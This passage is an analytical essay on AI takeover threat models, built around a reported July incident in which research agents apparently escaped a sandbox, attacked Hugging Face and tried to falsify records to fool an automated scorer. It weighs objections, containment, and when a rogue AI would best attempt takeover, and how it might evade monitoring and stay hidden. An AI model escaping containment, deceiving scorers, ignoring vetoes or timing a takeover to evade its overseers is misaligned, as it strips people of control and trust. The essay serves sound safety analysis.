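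Redwood Research makes the more modest claim that coordination among agents could make a later takeover possible even if the models remain mostly short-sighted. Harmful ideas could spread into future models, or agents could badly damage security or leave a lasting foothold in the company. On this view, a later model with long-term aims could exploit what earlier agents without such aims had left behind, much as the agents of 19 July built on their predecessors' messages.

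This seems to me the most plausible version of the argument. It doesn't require short-sighted agents to become patient, but it still requires a planner at the end. The result would be a planned takeover that unplanned acquisitions had made much easier.

### Objections

One reader of Redwood Research's blog calls the progression from score-seeking to takeover a coherent threat model, but "not a conclusion established by" the July incident. The reader adds that even score-seeking is an inference from the agents' behaviour. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the incident as proof. The incident supports the early steps, because agents did seek shared resources and pass on their work, but it provides almost no evidence about the last two, because governments were not involved.

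#### How would agents take control?

The last step is the vaguest, and readers of Cotra's essay asked what the agents would actually do. The agents might stage a coup with robots, threaten people with biological or nuclear weapons, or persuade people to hand over power, but most of these seem out of reach for agents in the next few months.

Cotra's argument allows for a later takeover. She expects competition to push countries into using AI strategists, drone fleets and robots, many of them run by copies of the same model. Patel adds that, from 2028, OpenAI and Anthropic will own most of the world's computing power, so an intruder that controlled both companies would control most of the computing power that AI runs on.

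But a government can depend on a supplier without obeying it. It could buy models from several companies, keep its most dangerous weapons under human control, or practise working without AI. Each precaution would make it harder to turn control of a developer into control of a country. Competition might discourage governments from taking them, but Cotra's argument does not show that it would.

AI systems also depend on people. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as systems that could keep running and expand without any human labour. They would need to operate their own power plants, mines and chip factories. Until they can, a rogue deployment that got rid of people would soon lose its electricity. It could still rule through people who obeyed it out of fear or for gain, but it would be vulnerable if enough of them refused.

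#### Was it just bad containment?

Another objection is that OpenAI simply failed to contain its agents. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, calls the incident a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure", because the model ran for days without human monitoring in a sandbox it could escape. If so, ordinary precautions such as disconnecting the test machines might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Mowshowitz is not reassured, because he also blames the model's behaviour.

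Better containment is a good answer to part of Cotra's argument. A test that runs for an hour on an isolated machine gives agents little chance to build anything lasting. Containment helps less with the agents a company uses for research, because they need access to code and computing power, and some may need to start other agents. The company can restrict and monitor that access, but it can't remove it without giving up much of the agents' work.

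#### Aimed at a scorer

METR found that at least 20% of the July agents clearly wanted to tamper with the records of their actions, and in every case it saw, they wanted to deceive an automated scorer. The agents showed little interest in people, so they seem poorly prepared to overpower humans.

Cotra calls this one of the most comforting features of the incident, but she thinks it was fragile. The same models can write poetry and give advice about family problems, so they understand people quite well. The agents seem to have got the idea for their projects from a published description of the test. If the description had said that people checked the results, she expects the agents would have tried just as hard to deceive those people.

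This is plausible but hard to test. OpenAI told METR that even its own researchers could not use the withdrawn research model. Cotra thinks that was a mistake, since experiments in a more secure setting could have shown which conditions made the behaviour worse. For now, the objection describes what happened in July well, but it is a weak prediction of how later agents will behave, since they may have more reason to take people into account.

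### Would early attempts give people warning?

Sceptics can also hope that an AI agent that wanted lasting control would try to take it too soon. If it waited, it might become more powerful, but its developer might retrain or replace it first, and the next version might not share its aims.

Suppose a takeover attempt by an AI system would have a 2% chance of success now, and that this chance rises by two percentage points each month. If the developer also has a 20% chance each month of replacing the system, the system does best to wait three or four months. It then acts with only an 8–10% chance of success. Most such attempts would fail, and people would learn from them that something was badly wrong.

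If the chance of replacement is only 2% a month, the AI's best time to act is about four years away, when success is almost certain. This makes the third step of Cotra's argument more worrying, because replacement is not much of a threat to a rogue deployment that can pass on its aims to each new model. Such a deployment has less reason to hurry, so the developer would not get the warning that an early, clumsy attempt might have given.

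Real agents may not calculate so carefully. Many AI systems still plan poorly over long periods, so the first ones capable of serious harm might misjudge their chances. Having more instances also makes it more likely that one acts too soon. If each of 1,000 instances independently has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given month, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. The July agents could restrain one another to some extent by posting holds and vetoes, but some agents ignored these. A weak system might also decide that a takeover was not worth attempting, and bargain with people instead.

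Agents without a plan are even less likely to wait for the right moment. They take access when it helps with the task, whether or not anyone is ready to stop them. This is partly why the July agents were so conspicuous. As long as agents don't plan their acquisitions, people have good reason to expect more incidents they can survive and learn from.

It is less certain that they would recognise the incidents. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the events of July "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". Those events became public because the agents attacked another company, which they had little need to do. A rogue deployment that took some of its developer's computing power and altered its training data could be far more dangerous without harming any outsider. The investigators could also read the agents' reasoning in English. If future models reason in a form that people cannot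 read, investigators may have to rely on another AI to explain it.

A developer could also make warning signs harder to detect. If it withdraws every model that misbehaves and adjusts its training until one passes, it may have fixed the problem or only produced a model that doesn't show it. Cotra recommends fixing the training tasks that reward cheating and keeping the systems that monitor agents separate from those that reward them, but she does not think this would be enough on its own.

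A rogue deployment might also have to stay hidden for a long time. Patel suspects that AI systems will not begin to improve AI research dramatically until the 2030s. Cotra has a wide range of dates in mind, and agrees that slower progress would give people more chances to notice a rogue deployment. If staff had a 5% chance of discovering it each month, they would have an 84% chance of finding it within three years. But if the deployment had weakened the company's monitoring enough to cut the monthly chance to 1%, it would have about a 70% chance of staying hidden for three years.
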